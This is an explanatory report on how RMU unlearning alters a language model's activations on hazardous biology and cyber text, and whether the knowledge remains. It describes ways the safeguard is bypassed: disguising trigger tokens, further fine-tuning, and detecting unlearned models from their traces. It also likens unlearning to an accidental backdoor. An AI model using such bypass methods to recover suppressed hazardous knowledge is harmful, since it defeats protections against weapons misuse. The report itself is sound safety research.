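# How RMU unlearning changes a language model's activations, and whether the knowledge survives

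## What is RMU and what does it train a model to do?

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is a way of retraining a language model so that it stops answering questions about a chosen dangerous subject but still answers questions about everything else. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it alongside a test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Researchers call this kind of retraining "unlearning" after its aim, but a model that no longer answers may either have lost the knowledge or still have it and be blocked from using it in its answers.

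Most of the detailed work on which of these RMU achieves dates from 2024 and concerns models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by 2026 standards. Researchers still commonly compare newer methods with RMU. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a newer technique with RMU on Zephyr-7B, one of the models that Li and colleagues used.

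A model trained on much of the public scientific literature picks up knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon. Developers usually respond by training the model to refuse requests for it. But the knowledge stays in the model, and users keep finding wordings (jailbreaks) that get past the refusals. Li and colleagues argue that a jailbreak would be of little use to an attacker if unlearning had removed the knowledge.

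A developer that keeps a model on its own servers and sells access through an interface (an API) can back up unlearning by screening questions and answers and cutting off suspicious customers. The developer loses these safeguards once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without filters, inspect the computation midway, edit it, or train the model further. Unlearning in an open model therefore has to hold against people who can change the model, as well as people who can only send it questions.

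### The parts of the model that RMU touches

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. To do this, it turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that a layer computes for one token. The activations that matter for RMU are the values of the residual stream just after one particular layer.

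Each layer has two main components. Attention carries information from one token to another, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. RMU retrains only the MLP, which consists of thousands of neurons, each with two sets of weights. The input weights determine how strongly the neuron fires in response to the residual stream. The output weights form a vector, which the neuron multiplies by the strength of its firing and adds to the stream.

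The norm of a vector is its length. By the Pythagorean theorem, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5, and the same rule works for vectors of several thousand numbers. We write the norm of v as ‖v‖. The distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference.

### The loss, term by term

RMU is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of text. Training works by lowering a number called the loss. Language-model training ordinarily computes the loss from the model's predictions, but RMU computes it only from the activations at one layer, called the target layer.

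The method needs two collections of text. The forget set contains material whose content the model should lose, and the retain set contains material on which the model should stay as it was. It also needs an untouched copy of the base model (the model before unlearning) for comparison. Write h(t) for the activation that the model in training computes for a token t at the target layer, and h₀(t) for the activation that the base model computes for the same token. Li and colleagues then define:

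forget term = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain term = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

loss = forget term + α × retain term

The forget term is the squared distance between the model's activation on hazardous text and a target vector c·u, where u is a random vector of norm 1 and c, the steering coefficient, sets the target's length. The retain term is the squared distance between the updated model's activation and the original model's on harmless text. The retain weight α sets how much the retain term counts relative to the forget term.

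RMU draws u at random once, before training starts, and keeps it fixed, so every token of every hazardous passage has the same target. The direction of u has no meaning. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations in a direction meant to resemble those of a novice in the subject. After further experiments, Li and colleagues concluded that CUT worked because it increased the activations' norm, regardless of the vector's direction. They replaced the novice direction with a random one and lost no performance.

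("Random" needs a small qualification. The recipe draws each entry of u between 0 and 1, then scales the whole to norm 1, so no entry is ever negative. Two vectors drawn this way in a space of thousands of dimensions lie about 41 degrees apart. Vectors drawn evenly from all directions would be close to perpendicular.)

RMU trains the model to produce a certain vector partway through its computation whenever the text resembles the forget set. The method relies on the rest of the model failing to do anything useful with that vector. The loss does not involve questions, facts or wrong answers.

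### Settings

For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues set the target layer to 7, c to 6.5 and α to 1200. They chose this early layer after searching over layers. Why an early layer works and how large c must be depend on how the later layers respond. Training changes weights only in the target layer and the two before it, so layers 8 onwards keep the base model's weights.

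In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure with the same c and α, and also updated three layers. They ran 500 updates on batches of four, with passages of at most 512 tokens for biology and 768 for cybersecurity. This is a tiny amount of text compared with a model's original training data.

Li and colleagues write that they confine the changes to the MLPs, on the view that MLPs encode the model's knowledge. The released implementation is narrower still, according to Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note on the inner workings of the released Zephyr model. They report that the code changes only the output weights of the MLP neurons and leaves the input weights alone. If so, each neuron in the three layers keeps its old rule for when to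 fire, and training changes only what it adds to the residual stream when it does. (The firing itself can still shift in the second and third of these layers, because their input already contains the changed output of the layer before.)

For the biology forget set, Li and colleagues collected the research papers that the test questions came from. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from GitHub and used a language model to filter them for relevance. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also built retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but RMU performed better when the retain set was clearly different in content from the forget set, because closely related text could reteach the model what it was supposed to unlearn.

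### One training step in two dimensions

A toy example with two-dimensional vectors shows how the loss terms affect the weights. Let the unit vector u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 5, so the target vector is (3, 4). A hazardous token has the activation (1, 0) and a harmless one has (0, 1). Training can change only the output weights of one neuron, which fires with strength 1 on the hazardous token and 0.1 on the harmless one.

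Before the first step, the forget term is 2² + 4² = 20. The retain term and its gradient are both 0 because the model has not yet changed. Training moves the weights along the negative gradient, the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which here points straight towards the target. The negative gradient is twice the remaining difference, or (4, 8), so with a step size of 0.05 the neuron's output weights change by (0.2, 0.4). The hazardous activation moves from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0.4). Its norm rises from 1 to about 1.26, and the forget term falls to 16.2.

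However, the neuron also fires a little on the harmless token, so the activation there has shifted a tenth as much, to (0.02, 1.04). Its squared distance from the base model's value is only 0.002, but multiplying by an α of 1200 makes the retain term 2.4. At the next step, the forget term pulls the neuron's output weights by (3.6, 7.2) towards the target, and the retain term pulls them by (4.8, 9.6) the other way. The retain term's pull is larger, so the weights move back. They settle with the hazardous activation at about (1.15, 0.31), close to where it began.

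If the neuron instead fires with strength 0.01 on the harmless token, the retain term pulls back by only about (0.05, 0.1) after the same first step. The weights keep changing until the hazardous activation reaches about (2.8, 3.6), most of the way to the target.

Real training averages over many tokens, adjusts thousands of neurons together and uses a more complex rule for the size of each step. But the toy case helps explain why α can be so lopsided. Training can still redirect neurons that fire on hazardous text and almost never on Wikipedia articles, while the retain term holds nearly everything else in place.

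### What happened to the test scores

The WMDP test consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Of these, 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge and are not supposed to contain it, so the compilers removed items that experts had flagged as sensitive before releasing the test. Li and colleagues count whichever of the letters A, B, C and D receives the highest logit as the model's answer. They check for wider damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

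The table gives the settings and results that Li and colleagues report for three models. Accuracies are percentages, before and after unlearning.

| Model | Target layer | c | α | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

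After RMU, Zephyr-7B scores 32.5 points lower on biology and one point lower on MMLU. Guessing would score 25%, so its biology score falls from 38.7 points above chance to 6.2 points above. Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment and got slightly lower scores on both tests, 28.8% on biology and 56.8% on MMLU, so the result does not depend on a single run.

Three older unlearning methods did much worse in the same comparison. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 43.8% and its MMLU score by about seven points. LLMU lowered the MMLU score by over thirteen points and left the biology score at 59.5%. RMU also had little effect on conversation, lowering Zephyr-7B's score on MT-Bench, a test of fluency and helpfulness in chat, from 7.33 to 7.10.

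The one-point loss on MMLU is an average over 57 subjects, and some subjects lost much more. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance, on the virology questions and from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security. College biology lost about five points and college computer science one. Li and colleagues attribute this imprecision to the retain set, because Wikitext alone does not specify exactly what to unlearn and what to keep. In the toy case, too, the retain term gives little protection to a neuron that is used for ordinary virology but seldom fires on Wikipedia articles.

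The chemistry score stayed at 45.8%. Li and colleagues had left chemistry out of the unlearning because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

RMU's effect also extends to questions outside the public test. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, and Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. These scores don't show what happened to the knowledge inside the model.

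### The attacker that the authors had in mind

All of these scores come from the model's outputs, which fits the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and by what means). Li and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the weights and that the attacker reaches the model through an API, receiving only tokens and logits. Even if customers can fine-tune the model through the API, the provider can apply unlearning afterwards, just before serving the result, so such an attacker never gets to train the unlearned model.

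They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, which did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreak text also failed on two sample questions put to the unlearned Yi-34B. They concluded from the probes that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. But in discussing robustness, they acknowledge that the method, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

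The WMDP paper also tested further training of the unlearned model, using the first release of the method and the benchmark, and reported that it restored the cybersecurity score. It concluded that, for openly released models, RMU only reduces the risk from people who run the downloaded model unchanged. In a comment on Arditi and Chughtai's note, a WMDP co-author repeated that the paper had mostly considered fine-tuning through an API, and wondered whether RMU should still count as an unlearning method.

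## What happens to the activations when hazardous text appears?

Li and colleagues published the weights of the unlearned Zephyr-7B, and the base model is also public, so anyone can run the same prompt through both and compare their activations layer by layer. Arditi and Chughtai did this in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, using a handful of prompts about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They looked at the last token of each prompt because the model predicts the first word of its answer from the activation there.

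They compared both the lengths and the directions of the activations, using cosine similarity for the directions. To compute it, you multiply two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two norms. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the toy example of the previous section, the hazardous activation began at (1, 0) and could get to about (2.8, 3.6). The cosine similarity between these two vectors is 0.61, and the norm goes from 1 to about 4.6.

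### Where the change appears

On hazardous prompts, the activations of the original and unlearned models stay close until the input of layer 8, where their cosine similarity drops sharply and the norm of the unlearned model's activations jumps. The input of layer 8 is the output of layer 7, the target layer, so the change appears exactly where RMU's loss is applied. RMU also retrains layers 5 and 6, but these seem to shift the activations much less. Arditi and Chughtai report these results as plots from a few prompts, so the location of the change is clearer than its size.

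Arditi and Chughtai suggest that, roughly, RMU adds a large random vector to the residual stream before layer 8 in hazardous contexts and otherwise leaves the activations unchanged. Later measurements mostly support the claim about hazardous contexts, although the trigger is closer to a hazardous-looking word than a hazardous context. The claim that activations are otherwise unchanged is only approximately true.

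### How close the activations come to the target

Dang and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity between u and the layer-7 activations on forget-set text, in models trained with different values of the steering coefficient c. The cosines rose with c, and at the larger values of c most were close to 1.

Simple geometry gives the same trend. Suppose that training brings an activation to c·u plus a leftover part at right angles to u, with a made-up norm of 2. The cosine with u is then c/√(c² + 4), which is 0.71 for c = 2, 0.96 for c = 6.5 and 0.998 for c = 30. The larger c is, the less the leftover part affects the activation's direction. But raising c lowered the MMLU score as well as the WMDP score.

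In the same paper, Dang and colleagues tracked activation norms during training, keeping c at 6.5 and moving the target layer from 3 to 31. With target layers 3 to 10, the norms on forget-set text started below 6.5 and grew towards it. From layer 11 on, they started above 6.5 and training left them unchanged. The forget term never converged for these later layers, and unlearning was ineffective.

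The loss pulls the activation norm towards c. At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B this increases the norm, but it would decrease a norm that started above c, so describing RMU as a method that makes activations longer is a little misleading.

### How random is the random vector?

Because u has no negative entries, two independent draws of u lie only about 41 degrees apart. That angle was calculated for this report and doesn't come from any of the papers.

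Let x and y be two independent numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The average of x·y is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the average of x² is 1/3. For two vectors with n such entries, the sum of the products is therefore about n/4, and each squared norm is about n/3. Hence:

expected cosine ≈ (n/4) / (n/3) = (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75

Scaling the vectors to norm 1 doesn't affect the angle, and with thousands of entries almost every pair comes out very near 0.75.

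An activation that lies exactly along one draw of u has a cosine of 0.75 with another draw that the model never trained on, and a vector whose entries are all equal has a cosine of about 0.87 with any draw. For the cosines above, a value of 0.8 with u would therefore be weak evidence that the model had learned its own target, whereas a peak near 1 is strong evidence. Because random draws of u are similar to each other, two RMU runs on the same base model with different draws should push activations on hazardous text in broadly similar directions.

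### What sets the change off

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) gave the released Zephyr model a chat prompt containing a multiple-choice question on hazardous biology. They then computed the cosine similarity between the activations of every pair of tokens in the prompt.

At layer 7, the activations for the first 22 tokens were moderately similar to one another. Token 23 was "vir", the first fragment of "virulence". The activations for the tokens after it had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another and looked very different from those at the start. The base model's activations formed no such group on the same prompt. Łucki and colleagues compare the effect to a step function, which is zero up to some point and then jumps to its full value.

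A hazardous word can't change the activations of the text before it, because attention in models like Zephyr lets each token draw only on earlier tokens. It can change the activations of the words that follow, even harmless ones, because attention carries information from the hazardous word to them and the retrained MLP neurons respond to that information there too. The main exceptions were a few chat-formatting tokens near the end, whose activations are also unusual in the base model.

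The later layers transformed the activations further, and by layers 20 and 31 the similarity between tokens had settled at about 0.3. Tokens' activations can become distinct from one another again and still be far from their values in the base model, so the lower similarity doesn't mean that the later layers had undone RMU's changes.

The evidence so far comes from a single prompt. Łucki and colleagues also compared activations on many WMDP questions with activations on Wikipedia text, and a straight line separated the two groups almost completely. This is consistent with the single-prompt result, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Exam questions and encyclopedia articles differ in subject and format, so some of the separation might exist in the base model too.

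Łucki and colleagues disguised the tokens that trigger the change in activations while preserving the meaning of the biology questions. On these altered questions, the unlearned model scored within 2.2 points of the base model. Altering the questions without targeting those tokens had no significant effect on the score. The retrained layers therefore seem to respond largely to the surface form of the text. Łucki and colleagues had expected something like this because early layers mostly handle surface features.

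### How the output decays

Because RMU reacts to words, it sometimes disrupts answers to harmless questions. Łucki and colleagues asked the unlearned model how to protect oneself from bacteria. The answer began with sensible advice about washing hands for 20 seconds, then recommended a "hand sananitizer", and then broke down into meaningless sentences and finally repeated fragments. Questions about viruses and pathogens also degraded the output. The model still worked well on subjects further from biology, but it did not distinguish malicious questions from well-meant ones.

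Łucki and colleagues hypothesize a feedback loop in which a mildly hazardous word in the question leads to an answer with more such words, each of which disturbs the residual stream further. Some gradual process like this seems necessary. Arditi and Chughtai's sample outputs for openly hazardous questions are nonsense from the first word, and one is little more than "The" and blank lines. If every trigger switched on the full change at once, the bacteria answer should have failed immediately too. Perhaps weaker words cause a smaller change.

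Once the model's output starts to fail, it doesn't recover. When Łucki and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a correct answer, at various lengths, it still continued with nonsense.

They also measured the damage using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. They had the base model write 50-token continuations of WMDP biology questions, then calculated the perplexity of both the base and unlearned models on those continuations. The unlearned model's perplexity was about 2,370, roughly 1,600 times the base model's. When they disguised the triggering words in the questions, the ratio fell to about 16.

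The figure of 1,600 comes from comparing the models on text the base model wrote, and any model predicts its own writing well. The figure implies a perplexity of only about 1.5 for the base model. In the other direction, the base model's perplexity on the unlearned model's output was only 19, or 70 with the chat format. That output is plainly worse as text, but it is repetitive, and repetition is easy to predict. The 1,600 is best read as a measure of how improbable the right continuation has become, not of how bad the unlearned model's own writing is.

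### Forget-set words as accidental triggers

A user could run into this behaviour without asking about weapons. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a harmless question contains a word from the forget set.

Some researchers describe unlearning as accidentally planting a backdoor. In a deliberate backdoor attack, an attacker adds poisoned examples to a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger word appears, then does what the attacker wants. In RMU, the forget set corresponds to the poisoned examples, its hazardous words to the triggers, and the target vector c·u to the response that training attaches to those triggers. The retain term acts as a kind of defence against the backdoor. The comparison implies that the model learns to link certain words to a useless activation,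 even when they appear in harmless text, but not that it gains a malicious ability.

Dang and colleagues tested this by replacing one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. The question and the right answer stay the same, so a model that handles the term normally shouldn't become less accurate. The base model scored slightly higher on the altered questions, plausibly because a virus is easy to rule out as the answer to a question about a subject like law.

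The unlearned model lost 9.5 points. The table gives accuracies in percent for Zephyr-7B, with the WMDP column averaging biology and cybersecurity.

| Model | WMDP | MMLU | Altered MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| RMU with weight decay | 28.9 | 57.1 | 49.7 |
| RMU with dropout | 29.5 | 57.1 | 49.4 |
| RMU with random noise | 29.8 | 56.9 | 52.3 |

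RMU appears to lower accuracy on ordinary MMLU by less than two points. When one stray term is added to a wrong option, the gap to the base model grows to 12.5 points. The usual check for wider damage misses this because few MMLU questions contain such terms.

Dang and colleagues also tested six unlearning methods that work on the model's outputs, by making its original answers less likely or refusals more likely. Models trained with these methods lost 43% of their accuracy on average, compared with 23% for RMU and two closely related methods.

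The theoretical account assumes that a forget-set word in a harmless question adds a small amount of random noise to the activation, with mean zero and variance η. If the noise is small, the later layers transform it almost linearly, so the output also shifts randomly, and by more when η is larger. A longer target vector (a larger c) should therefore cause larger shifts and more errors. In the experiments, accuracy on the altered questions did fall as c rose.

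The assumption fits RMU only loosely. Dang and colleagues report that the shifts they measured look roughly like noise centred on zero. But RMU trains activations towards one fixed vector, and on the hazardous prompt that Łucki and colleagues examined, the later tokens clearly shared a direction. A strong trigger probably shifts the activations in a definite direction, with only some scatter around it.

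### The noise remedy

The remedy, random noise augmentation, changes only the retain term. The training target for a harmless token t becomes h₀(t) + δ instead of the base model's activation h₀(t), where δ is a small random vector drawn anew for each retain text. This is meant to blur the boundary between activations that contain a trigger and those that don't, so that a single word has less effect. The method needs no extra passes through the model.

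Dang and colleagues also derive an approximate probability that the remedied model's loss does not rise when a trigger word appears:

probability ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) × arctan( √(η/ν) / (1 + r) )

Here ν is the variance of the added noise, and r is how many times more sensitive the loss is to small changes in the activation when the trigger word is present. With ν equal to η and r equal to 1, the probability is about 35%. Quadrupling ν raises it to 42%. It cannot exceed 50%, where a trigger word is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. In the experiments, more noise helped up to a point and then began to do harm.

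For RMU on Zephyr-7B, the remedy raised accuracy on the altered questions from 47.3% to 52.3% and did not change accuracy on ordinary MMLU. That recovers 5 of the 12.5 points between the unlearned model and the base model, or 40%, though the paper's text gives a recovery rate of 34.2%. The WMDP score rose by 1.6 points, so the unlearning was slightly less effective. On eight other tests, including commonsense reasoning and truthfulness, RMU's scores changed by less than a point.

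It isn't obvious why the remedy works as well as it does. Because δ averages to zero, adding it to the target raises the average retain term by a constant and leaves its minimum in the same place, so any benefit must come from making the training steps less exact. Two standard ways of keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely, weight decay (shrinking the weights a little at each step) and dropout (switching off random entries during training), gave RMU nearly half as much gain. The remedy did much better on a variant of RMU that adapts the target's length to each text, raising its accuracy on the altered questions from 43.3% to 56.6%.

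Dang and colleagues describe RMU as hiding knowledge behind a trigger, and say the noise makes the model respond less sharply to that trigger. They do not claim that either one removes the knowledge. Models trained with the noise also regained the unlearned answers faster under further training.

### Traces on harmless text

The retain term is supposed to keep the model unchanged when no trigger is present. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, tested how well this holds by training classifiers to tell an unlearned model from its base model. They applied RMU to four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and collected responses to WMDP questions, MMLU questions and everyday chat prompts. Some classifiers took the text of a response as input, and others took the activations after the last layer, just before the model turns them into logits. Random guessing would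 be right half the time.

Classifiers given the activations were right in 98% to almost 100% of cases on a test set of half hazardous and half harmless prompts. Their accuracy stayed high on the harmless prompts alone. When classifiers had only the text, their accuracy varied with the prompt and the model. For Zephyr-7B, it was 91% on responses to WMDP questions, where nonsensical output makes the model easy to identify, and 54%, close to guessing, on responses to MMLU questions. For Yi-34B, it was 96% even on MMLU.

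Someone reading Zephyr-7B's answers to harmless questions would therefore notice almost no sign of RMU, but someone with access to the activations could detect it. Some other methods leave clearer signs in the text. When Chen and colleagues ran the same test on negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model away from its original answers, Zephyr-7B's text alone was enough to detect unlearning with 99% to 100% accuracy.

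To find where the trace arises, Chen and colleagues took 3,000 responses to MMLU questions and projected the activations onto the direction in which they varied most. In Zephyr-7B, the two models differed visibly only in the output of the layer-7 MLP. In Yi-34B, they differed most in layers 13, 14 and 15. These are the layers RMU retrains when the target layer is 15, as it was for Yi-34B in the original paper. So even on harmless text, the retrained MLPs add something slightly different to the residual stream, in the same place where the large change appears on hazardous text.

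By the last layer, the two models' activations showed no visible difference along that main direction. The classifiers could still detect the trace, but it was in a more tangled form. Chen and colleagues also show a two-dimensional map in which the two models' final activations form separate clusters. But the mapping method used the labels, which encourages separation, so the classifiers' accuracy on new prompts is stronger evidence.

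These classifiers were trained on examples from both the unlearned model and its base model. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar model may have no such examples, and would need a classifier trained on other models. A classifier trained on Zephyr-7B was 99% accurate on Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B but only 75% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B. One trained on Llama-3.1-8B did little better than guessing on the other three models.

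Chen and colleagues worry that an attacker could use such traces to pick out the models worth attacking. They also tried to detect whether a prompt was about the unlearned subject, using the next-token probabilities of a model already known to be unlearned. This worked in over 70% of cases, but it was harder with RMU models than with NPO models.

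## Why does a change in an early layer ruin the model's answers?

RMU leaves the layers after the target layer unchanged, so the wrong answers must come from how those layers process an unfamiliar input. Normalisation, a small calculation the model performs before every attention and MLP step, explains much of this.

### What normalisation does to a long vector

Attention and the MLP don't receive the residual stream directly. The model copies the vector for each token and rescales the copy. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced the version that many current models use, RMSNorm. For a vector x with n entries:

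RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n)

Here γ is a list of n learned multipliers, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The root mean square is the norm divided by √n, so the formula is the same as:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (√n · x/‖x‖)

Before the multipliers are applied, every output has norm √n, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096 entries. The step keeps the direction of x but discards its length. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13).

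*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the first Llama models, describes applying this step to the input of each sublayer (attention or MLP) instead of the output, which makes training more stable. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so it uses RMSNorm too.

Now suppose that an activation is the sum of some useful content s and an added vector v at right angles to it. By the Pythagorean theorem, the norm of the sum is √(‖s‖² + ‖v‖²). Normalisation divides everything by this number, including the content. Without v, the content would make up the whole normalised input. With v, its norm shrinks to this share of its former value:

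share = ‖s‖ / √(‖s‖² + ‖v‖²)

If the content has norm 3 and the added vector has norm 6.5, the content's share of the total norm falls from 1 to 3/7.16, or about 0.42. If the added vector has norm 65, the share falls to about 0.05. The 6.5 is the value of c for Zephyr-7B, but the 3 is made up for illustration. The calculation also assumes that the content survives beside the added vector, which is a separate question.

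If the later layers only multiplied and added, they could still pass on the content of the weakened signal at 42% strength. But attention is very sensitive to signal strength. It computes a score for each earlier token by multiplying a vector derived from the current token with one derived from the earlier token. It then exponentiates the scores to get the weights that determine how much information to take from each earlier token.

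If both tokens carry the added vector, the part of the score that depends on their contents is multiplied by 0.42 once for each token, which leaves about 0.18 of its former size. Suppose one earlier token used to score 5 points higher than another, which gave it e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight. The gap shrinks to 0.88 points, so the token now receives only 2.4 times as much weight. If the added vector has norm 65, the two weights are almost equal. The added vector also adds new terms to the scores, which the later layers were not trained to handle.

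The tokens also become harder to tell apart. Take two tokens with perpendicular activations of norm 3, and add to both the same vector of norm 6.5, perpendicular to each. Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 42.25/51.25, or 0.82. With an added vector of norm 65, it rises to 0.998. Łucki and colleagues saw this kind of similarity at layer 7 after the first hazardous word. Attention then collects nearly the same information from each of these tokens.

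### How the damage reaches the output

One more normalisation comes after the last layer, just before the output matrix turns the vector into logits, as *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (2026) describes. The added vector could in principle shrink the useful content's share of the normalised vector there too. For Zephyr-7B this is unlikely to be the main cause, because the activations get longer with depth and already have norms above 6.5 from layer 11 on. If the useful content had a norm of 50 by the end, a leftover vector of norm 6.5 would reduce the content's share only to 0.99.

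Most of the damage probably happens soon after the target layer. Layers 8, 9 and 10 receive a distorted input, compute the wrong things from it and add the results to the residual stream, where later layers build on them. This would explain why the activations of different tokens can become distinct from one another again by layer 20 while the answers remain nonsense. With a much longer target vector, such as the c of 300 that Li and colleagues used for two larger models, the vector could persist through more layers.

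### The theory of lowered token confidence

Dang and colleagues offer a more formal account in their 2024 paper on steering. Let g stand for everything that the layers after the target layer do, and W for the output matrix. If h is the activation at the target layer, then:

logits = W·g(h)

The central assumption is that successful unlearning moves the activation of every token in a hazardous text to the target vector plus a small error:

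h = c·u + ε

They treat ε as random noise that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance η in every entry. Because ε is small, they replace g by a straight-line approximation around the target vector:

g(c·u + ε) ≈ g(c·u) + G·ε

G is a matrix of slopes, which describes how much each entry of the output changes when an entry of the input changes slightly. Multiplying normally distributed noise by a fixed matrix gives normally distributed noise again, so the logits follow a normal distribution too:

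mean = W·g(c·u)

covariance = η · W·G·Gᵀ·Wᵀ

The covariance describes how much each logit varies and how the logits vary together. Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns exchanged. In one dimension, if g(c·u) is 5, the slope of g there is 2, W is 1 and the noise has variance 0.01, then the logit has mean 5 and variance 0.04.

The mean does not depend on the question. Whatever the user asked, the later layers start from the same vector c·u and produce the same average logits, with only noise varying. On a multiple-choice test, a model in this state would choose the same letter most of the time, or choose letters without regard to the question. Either way, it would score about 25% if each letter is correct equally often.

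Dang and colleagues expected such logits to show up as low confidence, which earlier research had linked to wrong answers. They tested this with the maximum logit, the highest score the model gives any token in its vocabulary. They gave Zephyr-7B 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity before and after RMU. Each version generated 30 tokens per question, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and the researchers recorded the maximum logit at every step. The base model's values were widely spread, while the unlearned model's values formed a narrower, roughly bell-shaped distribution that peaked at a lower value.

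The lower maximum logit fits the theory, but it does not directly measure confidence. A model's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so the maximum can fall while confidence stays the same. For example, logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, −3 and −4. Measuring the probabilities would have been a better test.

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, give some indirect evidence about what this low confidence is like. They wanted to make a model unsure of easy science questions, train a probe to recognise the uncertainty in its activations, and then use the probe on the original model. In a preliminary trial on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they measured how often the probe rated a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.687 when trained without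 unlearning, 0.679 when trained on an RMU model, and 0.748 when trained on a model unlearned by gradient ascent, which trains the model away from the correct answers.

RMU reduced the gap between the probe's confidence and its accuracy from 0.230 to 0.172, while gradient ascent reduced it to 0.077. This suggests that RMU's effect on the activations doesn't closely resemble ordinary uncertainty. However, the trial was small and used one model, and results were reported for only one RMU setting.

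### Where the theory is loose

The theory's weakest point is its assumption that ε is random noise. The model's computation is fixed for a given prompt, so ε isn't random. It is what remains of the activation after subtracting c·u, and it can contain information about the question. Treating it as noise assumes that neither later layers nor someone examining the model could use that information.

It is also unclear whether ε is small. In the earlier illustration, the leftover content has norm 3, almost half the target's norm of 6.5. A linear approximation to more than twenty layers of attention and neurons may be inaccurate over that distance. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that these layers are highly nonlinear and that a complete analysis of them is infeasible.

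They also infer that the next token becomes independent of the tokens before it. But attention in the later layers still combines information from the whole prompt. The tokens before the first hazardous word keep roughly their ordinary activations, as Łucki and colleagues found in the chat prompt they examined, and the later layers can use them. The logits for a hazardous question could therefore still depend on its harmless opening.

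The role of c is also uncertain. Dang and colleagues argue that a larger c could make the logits more random, because the variance of c·u grows with c². But RMU draws u only once, so that variance describes how the target would differ between training runs, not how the logits differ between questions.

Normalisation seems to have the opposite effect. If x is close to c·u, a small change of length d perpendicular to u turns x by about d/c radians. A leftover of length 0.5 turns it by 0.077 radians when c is 6.5, but by only 0.0077 when c is 65. The same division by length appears in the gradient formula that Zhang and Sennrich derive for RMSNorm. A larger c should therefore make the later layers' input more uniform from one question to the next. The narrower spread of the maximum logits better fits this explanation, in which the answers would be bad because the logits hardly respond to the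 question rather than because they vary at random.

In their 2025 paper on stray forget-set words, Dang and colleagues connect random shifts to wrong answers by another route. If an activation moves by a small random amount with variance μ, the expected loss on the correct answer changes as follows:

expected loss after the shift ≈ loss before + (μ/2) × total curvature

The total curvature measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the current activation, summed over all directions. If the activation sits at the bottom of a bowl, a step in any direction raises the loss, so random steps raise it on average. The argument holds only if the loss curves upwards and the shift is small and has no preferred direction. RMU's shift on hazardous text is large and has a definite direction, so the formula describes noise in general better than it describes RMU.

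### Why the layer matters

Dang and colleagues found that RMU with c set to 6.5 works on Zephyr-7B only at target layers 3 to 10, because activations in later layers start out with a norm above c and stay above it.

One plausible reason training couldn't shorten the activations is that the retrained neurons can more easily lengthen activations towards a shared target than shorten them. To move an activation h to the target c·u, the model must add c·u − h. If h is short, this is close to c·u for every token, and a few neurons that fire on hazardous words can supply it. If h is long, the model must mostly cancel h, which is different for every token.

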